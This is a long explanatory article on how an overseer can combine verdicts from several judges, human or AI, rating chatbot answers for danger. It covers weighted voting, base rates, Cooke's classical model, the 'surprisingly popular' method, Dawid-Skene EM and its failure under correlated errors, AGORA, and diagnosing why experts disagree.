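An alarm from either judge is equally strong evidence of danger. Judge A's approval is almost no evidence of safety, because judge A approves nearly everything, while judge B's approval is strong evidence of safety. If safe and dangerous answers are equally common, an answer has a 79% chance of being dangerous when only judge B raises an alarm and a 34% chance when only judge A does. Weighting the judges by overall accuracy would produce a tie in both cases.

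### Rare faults

Most chatbot answers are not dangerous, and the overseer has to add this to the calculation as well. If a share b of answers is dangerous, the total starts at ln(b / (1 − b)) instead of zero. The table gives the probability that an answer is dangerous for the panel of one pharmacist and three non-experts, assuming that each of them misses faults as often as they raise false alarms:

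| Share of answers that are dangerous | Pharmacist alone says "dangerous" | Pharmacist says "dangerous", other three say "safe" | All four say "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 73% | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 23% | 77% |
| 1% | 8% | 3% | 23% |

If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, an answer that all four judges flag is still probably safe. Among 10,000 answers, all four would flag about 19 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 63 of the 9,900 safe ones.

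The overseer may still be right to reject the flagged answers, because missing a dangerous answer may do far more harm than rejecting a safe one. If it is 20 times as bad, the overseer should reject any answer with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. At a base rate of 1%, the overseer should then reject an answer flagged by the pharmacist working alone, but publish one that the pharmacist flagged and three non-experts approved. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers this more general problem, in which the best rule depends on the decision maker's preferences as well as the judges' competence, and sometimes requires more than a simple majority.

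The overseer has to estimate the base rate of dangerous answers from live work. A test set with extra dangerous answers would overstate that rate and lead the overseer to reject far too many answers.

### Weights from a short test

The overseer never knows a judge's competence exactly. A judge who gets 10 out of 10 test items right has estimated odds of 10 to 0, which gives an infinite weight, so nobody else on the panel can affect the verdict. If five judges are each right 75% of the time, there is a one in four chance that at least one gets a perfect score on ten items by luck. If exactly one does, the panel's accuracy falls from the 90% of a simple majority to that judge's 75%.

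The solution is to pull each estimate towards the group average. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive the best way to do this when the overseer knows how competence varies among judges and can describe it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. A judge who gets k of m test items right then has a weight of:

ln((α + k) / (β + m − k))

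The numbers α and β are equivalent to imaginary test items that every judge has already answered, α correctly and β incorrectly. For a pool whose average competence is 75%, the overseer might choose α = 6 and β = 2. A perfect score on ten items then gives a judge a weight of 2.08, which corresponds to a competence of 89%, and a perfect score on 50 items gives a weight of 3.33, or 97%.

Six correct and two incorrect imaginary answers suit a pool in which competence typically varies by about 14 percentage points around the average. If it varied by only 5 points, the overseer would need about 74 imaginary items instead of 8, and a judge's perfect score on ten real items would raise their estimated competence only to 78%. The judges would then get nearly equal weights, which is appropriate when their competence varies so little.

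Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five judges whose competence could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Weights adjusted in this way did best at every test length. The unadjusted log-odds weights needed about 60 test items per judge to overtake a much cruder rule that subtracts one half from each judge's score. In another simulation, with a fixed set of judges, they overtook it at about 13 items.

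### Cooke's classical model

The longest-running dispute about performance weights concerns experts who estimate quantities, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, experts first answer test questions from their field. For each question they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An overseer could use the same format to ask judges how many of last month's 10,000 chatbot answers contained a dangerous error.

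The model gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the p-value from a standard test of whether the true values fall within the expert's ranges as often as they should. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

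These weights can differ greatly. On ten test questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss one true value could score 0.68 for statistical accuracy, one who misses four could score 0.10, and one who misses six could score 0.002. In practice, the model often gives all the weight to one person.

Critics doubt that weights based on experts' answers to test questions help with new questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but this is a weak test because it used the same questions that set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison of 45 studies for testing weights on the questions that set them and for ranking the methods by the classical model's own formula.

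Tests on new questions have been less one-sided. In an analysis discussed in Cooke (2008), *Response to discussants*, Bob Clemen removed one question at a time, set the weights on the rest and then predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, a result at least that good being expected about one time in five if the methods were equally good. Cooke instead split the questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke's partial explanation is that removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and those weights are then used to predict its answer.

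The largest test is *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which covers 49 studies with 530 experts. It sets the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and tests them on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, because their ranges were narrower. Equal weights were slightly better on statistical accuracy, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43.

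The experts' weights were very unstable in a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and the share given to seven of them ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their results support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

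For an overseer who only wants a best estimate, most of the benefit seems to come from asking experts for ranges, rather than from weighting them by performance. The usual shortcut, averaging the experts' middle estimates, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those of equally weighted ones. Weighting by performance therefore added an improvement of only about 13%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of their middle estimates was 533. Combining their full distributions gave an estimate close to 200, with either equal or performance-based weights.

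The differences between experts appear to be real. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average statistical accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would produce two or three. Research from outside Cooke's group adds some indirect support. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a new method on held-out questions from 45 older studies, using a different score. The new method almost certainly did better than equal weights, but there was only a 66% probability that it did better than Cooke's.

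Related test questions are also a problem because one unexpected event can make an expert wrong on many of them at once, as Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An overseer would similarly learn much less about a judge from twenty questions about warfarin than from twenty about different drugs.

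An experiment with AI models suggests that weighting helps more when panel members differ in ability. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted each model by the probabilities it had given to the right answers on test questions in the same subject. On a difficult exam, a panel of three similarly strong models scored 88.0% with these weights and 87.0% by majority vote. With four more models of mixed ability, the weighted panel scored 87.8% and the majority 84.2%. The best single model scored 88.0%, so in the mixed panel the weights mostly offset the harm from adding weaker models.

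### Weighting by stated confidence

A judge's competence varies from item to item, and the judge may know which items are easy. The overseer can ask for a confidence c with each vote and weight the vote by ln(c / (1 − c)). Suppose one judge is 95% sure that an answer is dangerous and two are each 65% sure that it is safe. The "dangerous" vote has a weight of 2.94 and the two "safe" votes have a total weight of 1.24, so the panel rejects the answer.

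Weighting votes by stated confidence works only if the confidence is accurate. If that judge's "95%" verdicts are right only 75% of the time, the vote should count 1.10, and the panel should approve the answer. The overseer can correct for this by replacing each stated confidence with the judge's actual success rate on test items where the judge stated that confidence. This matters most when a judge claims certainty, because the vote would otherwise have infinite weight.

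Adding up judges' confidence can also count the same information several times. Suppose 10% of answers are dangerous, and five judges who know this each privately notice something suspicious and put the probability of danger at 30%. Treating their estimates as five independent votes for "safe" counts the 10% base rate five times and gives a probability of danger of about 1%. But each judge's own evidence raised the odds of danger from 1:9 to 3:7, nearly a fourfold increase. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the overseer has to count the base rate once and apply that increase five times, which gives a probability of about 99%.

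Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a similar effect among art professionals who judged whether paintings were worth more than $30,000. The professionals all knew that most paintings are worth less. For a painting worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging correctly, and the majority vote had a 10% chance.

Confidence carries some information. On 290 questions in the experiments by Prelec and colleagues, weighting votes by confidence produced about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority, although it barely helped in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues. Weighting by confidence cannot help a knowledgeable minority outvote a majority that is just as confident. For example, the many people who wrongly believed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania were roughly as sure as the people who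 knew it is not.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues propose also asking each person to predict how many of the others will give each answer. The overseer then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly answer "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg answer "no" but expect to be in the minority, because they understand why others make the mistake. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than people predicted on average, so the overseer chooses "no".

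Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone can't always settle such questions, even when everyone reasons perfectly. In their example, two-thirds of people answer "yes" with 67% confidence and one-third answer "no" with 83% confidence. Depending on the background facts, either answer could be correct with exactly these votes and confidence levels, and only people's predictions of how others will vote differ between the two cases.

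The same method could help the nurse who is the only one of five judges to know about warfarin. Suppose the other four each predict that 5% of the panel will call the ibuprofen answer dangerous, and the nurse predicts 20%. The actual share, 20%, is higher than the average prediction of 8%, so the method picks "dangerous". If the lone vote came from a careless judge who expected 90% of the panel to agree, the average prediction would be 22%, and the method would keep the majority's verdict. But if the careless judge expected only 50% to agree, the average would be 14%, and the method would pick the wrong answer. One person's guess can decide the result on a panel this small, so the method is safer with a few dozen judges.

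Prelec and colleagues tested the "surprisingly popular" method on 490 questions. Groups had 20 to 51 people, except in an online study of skin lesions, where 12 or 13 dermatologists saw each version of the survey. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. On the 290 questions with confidence ratings, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than the confidence-weighted vote. It also had the highest kappa in all seven studies.

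The method nearly halved errors on state capitals but reduced them by 14% on general knowledge questions. Every item in the state capital studies named the state's largest city, which encourages the mistake that the method corrects. The reduction on general knowledge was smaller although the researchers had chosen questions that the majority would get wrong about half the time. Most of the predictions on those questions were close to an even split, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority. An overseer can expect smaller gains on ordinary work, where the majority is usually right.

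Testing whether the method helps also takes many items. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a trial with 30 people and 50 questions showed a statistically significant advantage over majority voting only 40% of the time. The method can only bring out knowledge that some of the judges have, so it won't help if nobody on the panel has heard of the warfarin interaction.

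## Estimating reliability without an answer key

Weighting votes by competence requires measuring competence, but overseers often have many verdicts and few or no right answers to check them against. Crowdsourcing researchers, who study work done by many people online, have developed methods that estimate both the right answers and each judge's reliability from the verdicts alone. These methods can beat majority vote when judges make mistakes independently, but they can give the most weight to the people who are wrong when judges share mistakes.

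### The Dawid-Skene model

Most of these methods descend from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their model assumes that every item has one true answer, that each judge has a fixed confusion matrix, and that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer.

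Suppose judges label chatbot answers "safe" or "dangerous", and a share b of the answers is dangerous. The probability of a particular set of votes on one answer is:

b × (product of each judge's probability of voting that way if the answer is dangerous) + (1 − b) × (the same product if it is safe)

Multiplying this over all the answers gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole table of votes. The best estimates of b and the confusion matrices are the values that maximize the likelihood.

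The overseer needs the true answers to measure the judges' error rates, but needs those error rates to infer the true answers. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by starting with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote, and alternating between two steps until the estimates stop changing. The maximisation step estimates b and each judge's error rates as if the current guess were correct. The expectation step then uses Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each answer is dangerous. This amounts to a weighted vote that uses estimated error rates instead of measured ones.

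### Two rounds by hand

Suppose three judges each label the same 20 answers. In the table, D means "dangerous" and S means "safe". The last four columns give the estimated probability that an answer with those votes is dangerous.

| Votes of judges 1, 2, 3 | Answers | Majority vote | After round 1 | After round 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D D D | 5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| D D S | 2 | 100% | 90% | 89% | 95% |
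| D S D | 2 | 100% | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| S D D | 1 | 100% | 64% | 55% | 28% |
| D S S | 1 | 0% | 36% | 45% | 72% |
| S D S | 2 | 0% | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| S S D | 2 | 0% | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| S S S | 5 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The majority calls ten answers dangerous and ten safe. Judge 1 agrees with the majority on nine of the ten answers in each group, and judges 2 and 3 each agree with it on eight. The first estimates are therefore 90% for judge 1, 80% for each of the others, and 50% for b.

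Now take the answer that only judge 1 called dangerous. If it is dangerous, judge 1 was right and the others were wrong, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.018. If it is safe, judge 1 was wrong and the others were right, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.032. The probability that the answer is dangerous is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.032), or 36%.

In round 2, each answer counts as partly dangerous and partly safe, and the dangerous parts of all 20 answers add up to ten. Judge 1 flagged 5 × 0.993 + 4 × 0.9 + 0.36, or about 8.9 of those ten, so the estimate for judge 1 is 89%. The same calculation gives 76% for judges 2 and 3. With these rates, the disputed answer has a 45% chance of being dangerous. That chance passes 50% in round 4 and settles at 72%, while the estimated rates settle at 95% for judge 1 and 72% for the other two. The final labels differ from the majority vote on two of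 the 20 answers.

Judge 1 agrees with each of the others on 14 answers, but judges 2 and 3 agree with each other on only 12. If the three judges' errors are independent, judge 1 must be the most accurate. But the difference is only two answers, and if judges 2 and 3 had also agreed on 14, the model's accuracy estimates would have been the same for all three.

The method normally needs at least three judges, because two do not provide enough information to estimate b and both judges' error rates. The likelihood also stays the same if "safe" and "dangerous" are swapped along with every judge's error rates. Starting from the majority vote selects the solution in which the judges are mostly right, so the method fails if they are mostly wrong.

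### What later models add

Dawid and Skene's model treats all dangerous answers as equally hard to recognise. GLAD, published in 2009, gives each judge an ability and each item an easiness. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) states its formula for the probability that a judge is right:

1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

In GLAD, a judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. Easiness is normally positive, so a competent judge's accuracy on a two-option question can approach 50% but not fall below it. GLAD therefore cannot represent an item that misleads most competent people, such as a friendly answer that overlooks warfarin.

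MACE, from 2013, is designed to identify careless raters. It assumes that a judge either knows the true answer and gives it, or answers from personal habit, such as always clicking "safe". MACE can detect that the votes of a judge who always clicks "safe" contain no information, even if the judge is usually right because most of the correct answers are "safe".

Small samples can produce extreme estimates of a judge's reliability. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) adds prior distributions, which work like the imaginary items used to adjust weights from short tests. An overseer can give every judge the same prior, or give a more favourable one to an expert they have reason to trust.

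For RLHF, judges often choose the better of two answers instead of rating each one. The standard model, Bradley-Terry, gives each answer a score and predicts that the one with the higher score will usually win. Crowd-BT, also from 2013, adds a reliability for each judge, which is the probability that they report the preference correctly instead of reversing it. If perfectly reliable judges prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, a judge with 90% reliability will choose A 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74% of the time. A judge with 50% reliability is equally likely to choose either answer, so their choices provide no evidence about quality.

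### How these methods compare with majority vote

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) helped popularize crowdsourcing with *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, which examined how many non-experts it takes to match an expert. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate the emotions in 100 news headlines. The average rating of four non-experts agreed with a group of experts about as well as a single expert did. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten did not match an expert on fear.

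The ratio of four non-experts to one expert does not hold for tasks in general. The experts agreed only modestly with each other (a correlation of about 0.6), which made it easier to match one of them, and reading a headline requires no special training.

Snow and colleagues also measured each worker's error rates on items with known answers and weighted the votes accordingly. This raised accuracy over majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points in judging the order of events in a text.

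Raykar and colleagues tested a method that needs no known answers and uses features of the medical images as well as the doctors' labels. They measured how well it ranked cancers above harmless lesions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With one simulated expert and seven simulated novices, it scored 0.967, compared with 0.872 for majority vote. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions that had biopsy results, it scored 0.944, compared with 0.937 for majority vote. The simulated doctors made independent errors by design, but Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real doctors do not, since almost everyone recognises an advanced cancer.

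Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, compared 17 methods on five real data sets. These are the accuracies on the four that asked people to choose among fixed answers:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 89.7% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| Is a post positive? | 93.3% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| How relevant is a document? | 54.2% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
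| How adult is a website? | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

No method was best on every data set, and modelling difficulty did not consistently help. On the product task, the most accurate methods all used confusion matrices, which suited people who easily noticed when two products differed but often failed to recognise two listings of the same one. Some newer methods did much worse than majority vote, including one that fell to 64.6% on the product task. On the fifth data set, where people gave numerical ratings of emotion, a simple average beat every more complicated method.

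Recent work suggests that Dawid-Skene still brings a modest benefit when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained two classifiers on labels merged from simulated votes. Dawid-Skene labels raised the stronger classifier's F1 score by 1.2 to 1.8 points over majority labels. For the weaker classifier, the choice of method made less than a point of difference.

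Results are worse for panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on how one sentence relates to another. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main data set, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of this kind of gap, even when the researcher supplied the correct answers.

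### The outvoted expert

Suppose an overseer asks a pharmacist and four non-experts whether each of ten chatbot answers is safe. All five judge seven of the answers correctly. The other three answers recommend drugs that interact with warfarin. All four non-experts call these answers safe, while the pharmacist correctly calls them dangerous.

This example gives each judge a single accuracy instead of a confusion matrix, to keep the arithmetic short. EM starts from the majority vote, which is wrong on the three warfarin answers. Each non-expert matches that vote on all ten answers and the pharmacist matches it on seven, so EM rates the non-experts at 100% and the pharmacist at 70%. If the non-experts are never wrong, any answer they agree on must be correct, so the next round changes nothing and these ratings are final.

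A different starting point would not solve the problem. If EM began with the pharmacist's answers, it would stay there too, with the pharmacist at 100% and each non-expert at 70%. But the usual way to choose between two solutions is to take the one with the higher likelihood, and the wrong one wins easily:

- If the majority is right, the votes require the pharmacist to make three mistakes in ten, which has a likelihood of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022.
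- If the pharmacist is right, each of the four non-experts must make three mistakes in ten, which has a likelihood of about 0.0022⁴.

The first figure is about 90 million times the second. If people make mistakes independently, as the model assumes, four of them are extremely unlikely to make the same three mistakes. The overlap would be easy to explain if all four had learned from the same unreliable websites, but the model leaves out that possibility.

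More data makes this worse. If the same five judges labelled 100 answers in the same pattern, with 30 shared mistakes, the ratings would still be 100% and 70%, but the likelihood ratio would grow to about 10⁸⁰. The extra answers give a more precise estimate of how often the pharmacist disagrees with the others, but no evidence of who is right. Adding more non-experts with the same knowledge gap would also strengthen the wrong conclusion.

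### Real cases of the same failure

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) shows this happening with 13 AI agents that answered exam questions from the MMLU collection. Six were versions of one Llama model and were right only 43% to 49% of the time. Four were built on Qwen models and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Majority vote was right on 62.4% of 160 questions. The standard methods for estimating reliability did worse because they rated the six weak agents as the most reliable. The same software worked properly on agents with independent errors.

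Similar errors occur with medical tests and with people. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes applied a model like Dawid and Skene's to three hearing tests given to 666 people. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) compares the model's estimates with error rates measured against a known standard. The model estimated that the first test gave false alarms to 13% of people with normal hearing, when the real figure was 40%, and that it missed 16% of cases, when the real figure was 34%. Pepe and Janes conclude that such estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

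Spencer's other example is a survey that asked University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways. University records showed that 26% of those with a D or an F denied it on the first question, but the model estimated 2%. Someone who hides or forgets a bad grade on one question will probably do the same on the next, so the three answers agreed with each other and the model treated the agreement as accuracy.

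Spencer also describes an attempt to apply this kind of model to the trial judges and juries in Kalven and Zeisel's study. The estimated rate at which trial judges convicted innocent defendants in burglary and car theft cases was 0%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. That estimate is too uncertain to use, even before considering that a trial judge and a jury hear the same witnesses.

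### How to rescue the expert

The most reliable remedy is to look up the correct answers to some items, particularly those on which the pharmacist and the non-experts disagree. Checking unanimous verdicts cannot show which side is better, but the overseer still needs to check some of them for mistakes that everyone shares. Suppose the overseer looks up six disputed answers chosen at random, and the pharmacist is right about all of them. If both sides were equally likely to be right, this would happen only one time in 64.

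Adding the known answers to Dawid and Skene's model may not be enough, because the model would still treat the four non-experts as independent. Suppose the overseer has correctly measured the pharmacist's accuracy at 95% and each non-expert's at 70%, and all four non-experts disagree with the pharmacist. The pharmacist's vote multiplies the odds in favor of the pharmacist's answer by 19, but the non-experts' votes multiply the odds against it by (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30, so the model rates the non-experts' answer as more likely. The overseer should also use the known answers to check whether the non-experts miss the same items. If they do, following the pharmacist alone may be more accurate than combining all five votes.

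Berti-Equille found that, with 20 known answers, choosing the single best AI agent was more accurate than every method of combining votes on three of the four collections of questions.

A prior can also favour the pharmacist, but it has to be very strong. If it sets each non-expert's accuracy at 70%, the pharmacist's must be above 96.7% to outweigh all four. At 99%, the pharmacist's answer has a 77% chance of being right when all four disagree with it. A long record on test items would justify such a strong prior, but a job title would not, since credentials can be poor predictors of accuracy.

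The third remedy is a model that allows for correlated judges. The simplest version counts the four non-experts as one judge. The likelihood is then about 0.0022 whether the non-experts or the pharmacist made the three mistakes. This removes the majority's 90-million-to-one advantage, but it leaves the two explanations exactly tied, and many explanations in between fit equally well. Known answers or a justified prior can then break the tie without having to outweigh correlated votes that were counted as independent.

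The overseer also has to decide which judges to group together. Berti-Equille's method groups AI agents by their underlying model or by how often they agree, and counts each group as about one vote. This raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on the 160 MMLU questions, and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000 questions. But across 2,852 smaller panels, the method helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell these two cases apart without known answers.

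Biostatisticians reached a similar conclusion much earlier. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, studied models of medical tests with correlated errors. According to the National Institutes of Health, they showed that the estimates depend on which kind of correlation the model assumes, and that the data can rarely show which kind is right. In a follow-up paper, they found that knowing even a small percentage of the answers made the choice of model matter much less.

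*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how medical tests work to decide in advance, where possible, which ones are likely to share errors. The equivalent for human judges is to record which of them took the same course, work for the same employer or use the same AI tool. *JABER* (2026) takes a more flexible approach to labels produced by people and AI together. It considers two possible explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates both as new judgments arrive.

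The overseer should not treat the pharmacist as infallible either. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth did.

### AGORA and small evaluation sets

Dawid and Skene's model also needs a lot of data when judges use a rating scale. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, so five judges have 125. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) found that with 50 items, 86% of these cells had fewer than five observations. Ahn's method for combining AI judges uses five numbers per judge, or 25 in total.

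AGORA gives each item a hidden quality. Each judge has a sensitivity, which describes how strongly their ratings respond to quality, and a threshold for each step up the scale. The probability that a judge gives an item at least a 4, for example, is:

1 / (1 + exp(threshold − sensitivity × quality))

A judge with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1 has a 27% chance of giving at least a 4 to an item of average quality, which is 0 on this scale, and a 73% chance of doing so for an item with a quality of 1. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1, the chances are 48% and 52%, so this judge's ratings reveal very little about quality. Strict judges have higher thresholds than lenient ones, so AGORA can correct for a judge who rarely gives top marks. It also pulls the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero.

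Ahn tested a panel of five AI judges on news summaries, dialogue and translations that people had already rated. The table gives the rank correlation between the combined scores and the human ratings for the first two, where 1 means the same order:

| Method | 1,600 summaries | 50 summaries | 360 dialogue responses | 50 dialogue responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
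| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| GLAD | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| MACE | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.690 | 0.682 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 |

Dawid-Skene did almost as well as AGORA with all 1,600 summaries, but with only 50 it lost nearly all of its advantage over the simple average. On 30 other randomly chosen panels, it did worse than the simple average with 50 summaries. AGORA's gains are small, but it was ahead in every test in the table.

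Weighting judges by reliability helped most when some of them agreed with the rest of the panel much more than others did. Ahn measures this unevenness by calculating each judge's average correlation with the others, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels, this ratio correlated with AGORA's gain over the simple average at 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on dialogue. When Ahn added up to eight judges who rated at random, the simple average's score on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

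Two of these lessons probably carry over to people. An overseer with only a few hundred items should use a model that estimates only a few numbers per judge and allows for strict and lenient raters. Checking how unevenly the judges agree is also easy and needs no answer key, but it doesn't show which judges are right. The pharmacist would make the panel's agreement uneven, and AGORA would then reduce the pharmacist's influence, because it too treats agreement as evidence of quality and assumes that judges' errors are independent.

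The size of the gains may not carry over to human judges. Ahn's AI judges rated every item, while people in crowdsourcing projects often rate only a few each. In one of Raykar and colleagues' data sets, 94% of the possible person-item pairs had no label, which leaves much less overlap between judges for estimating reliability. People also get tired and improve with practice, but AGORA gives each judge a fixed sensitivity and fixed thresholds.

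### When majority vote is enough

Majority vote is usually enough when the judges are similarly competent, most of them are right on each kind of item, and no judge's errors dominate the panel. For example, on a panel of three, a judge who is right 85% of the time would not outvote two who agree with each other and are each right 75% of the time, even with votes weighted by accuracy. Estimating the weights would then add work and a chance of error without changing any verdicts.

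Having many judges per item also reduces the need for a model. Zheng and colleagues recommend majority vote as a simple option when each item has more than 20 answers. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) chooses majority vote for panels of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, citing earlier studies in which more complicated models fitted noise. Panels of this size can still share mistakes, since 20 people can miss the warfarin interaction as easily as four.

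Majority vote is also a sensible default when judges have few items in common. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that Dawid-Skene's error rate falls very quickly as information accumulates if its model is right, but notes that majority vote is more robust if the model is wrong.

Dawid-Skene is worth trying when the same judges have labelled hundreds of items and differ clearly in skill, or when some are careless or much stricter than others. In the simulations in *STABLEVAL* (2026), majority vote got much worse when up to 40% of the annotators were adversarial, while Dawid-Skene had the lowest error. The overseer can run both methods and look up the right answers to a random sample of the items on which they disagree. If majority vote is right at least as often on that sample, there is no reason to use Dawid-Skene, which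 is more complicated.

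## What to do when qualified judges still disagree

Suppose two pharmacists with excellent records rule on the same chatbot answer, which tells a patient on warfarin to take paracetamol and suggests a daily dose. One approves it and the other rejects it. One may have misread the answer. They may have understood the question differently, one judging whether the advice was accurate and the other whether a chatbot should give it at all. One may not know that paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect when a patient takes the maximum dose every day. Or they may agree on all of this but hold different standards. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the overseer has to find out why they disagree.

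### Four causes and a test for each

Slips show up when the same judges rate the same items twice. Suppose each pharmacist has a settled view of every answer but records the opposite 10% of the time. Each will then repeat their own verdict on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²). If their settled views are the same, they will also agree with each other on 82%, and slips explain all of their disagreement. If they agree on only 65%, their settled views must differ on some items. They agree on those items only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 18% of the time. Their settled views therefore differ on (0.82 − 0.65) / (0.82 − 0.18), or about 27%, of all items.

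Experts can be inconsistent on borderline cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites two studies of pathologists reading breast biopsies. For atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, agreement was 48% in one study. In the other, pathologists who read the same slide twice gave the same diagnosis 53% of the time. The studies are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement came from individual pathologists changing their minds.

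The overseer can test whether the question is unclear by rewriting the instructions, then giving the old version to half the judges and the new version to the rest. Borgohain and Mariathas provide indirect evidence that clearer questions could reduce disagreement. They analysed HealthBench, in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. A separate group of physicians had marked which questions lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved real medical uncertainty. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, but on only 13.4% of those with medical uncertainty alone and 13.2% of those with neither. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it might remain even if the questions were clearer.

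New instructions can also hide a difference in standards. If the overseer tells judges to reject any answer that mentions a dose to a patient on warfarin, the two pharmacists will agree only because the overseer has decided for them. The overseer should ask each judge whether the new wording matches how they understood the question or adds a rule they would not have chosen.

To test whether missing knowledge explains a disagreement, each judge should see the evidence the others relied on, without names or votes, and then give a new private verdict. Judges should also rerate some items without new evidence for comparison, since they will change some verdicts anyway. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts checked whether AI coding systems had met 365 requirements. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of them, partly because they had missed evidence,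 such as a small but serious bug, and had resolved ambiguities differently. The experts then debated the evidence until they agreed on every requirement, which took 28.5 hours on top of the 58 they had already spent. Evidence seems to have settled many of the disputes, but the researchers had asked for a consensus, so some experts may have given in without being persuaded.

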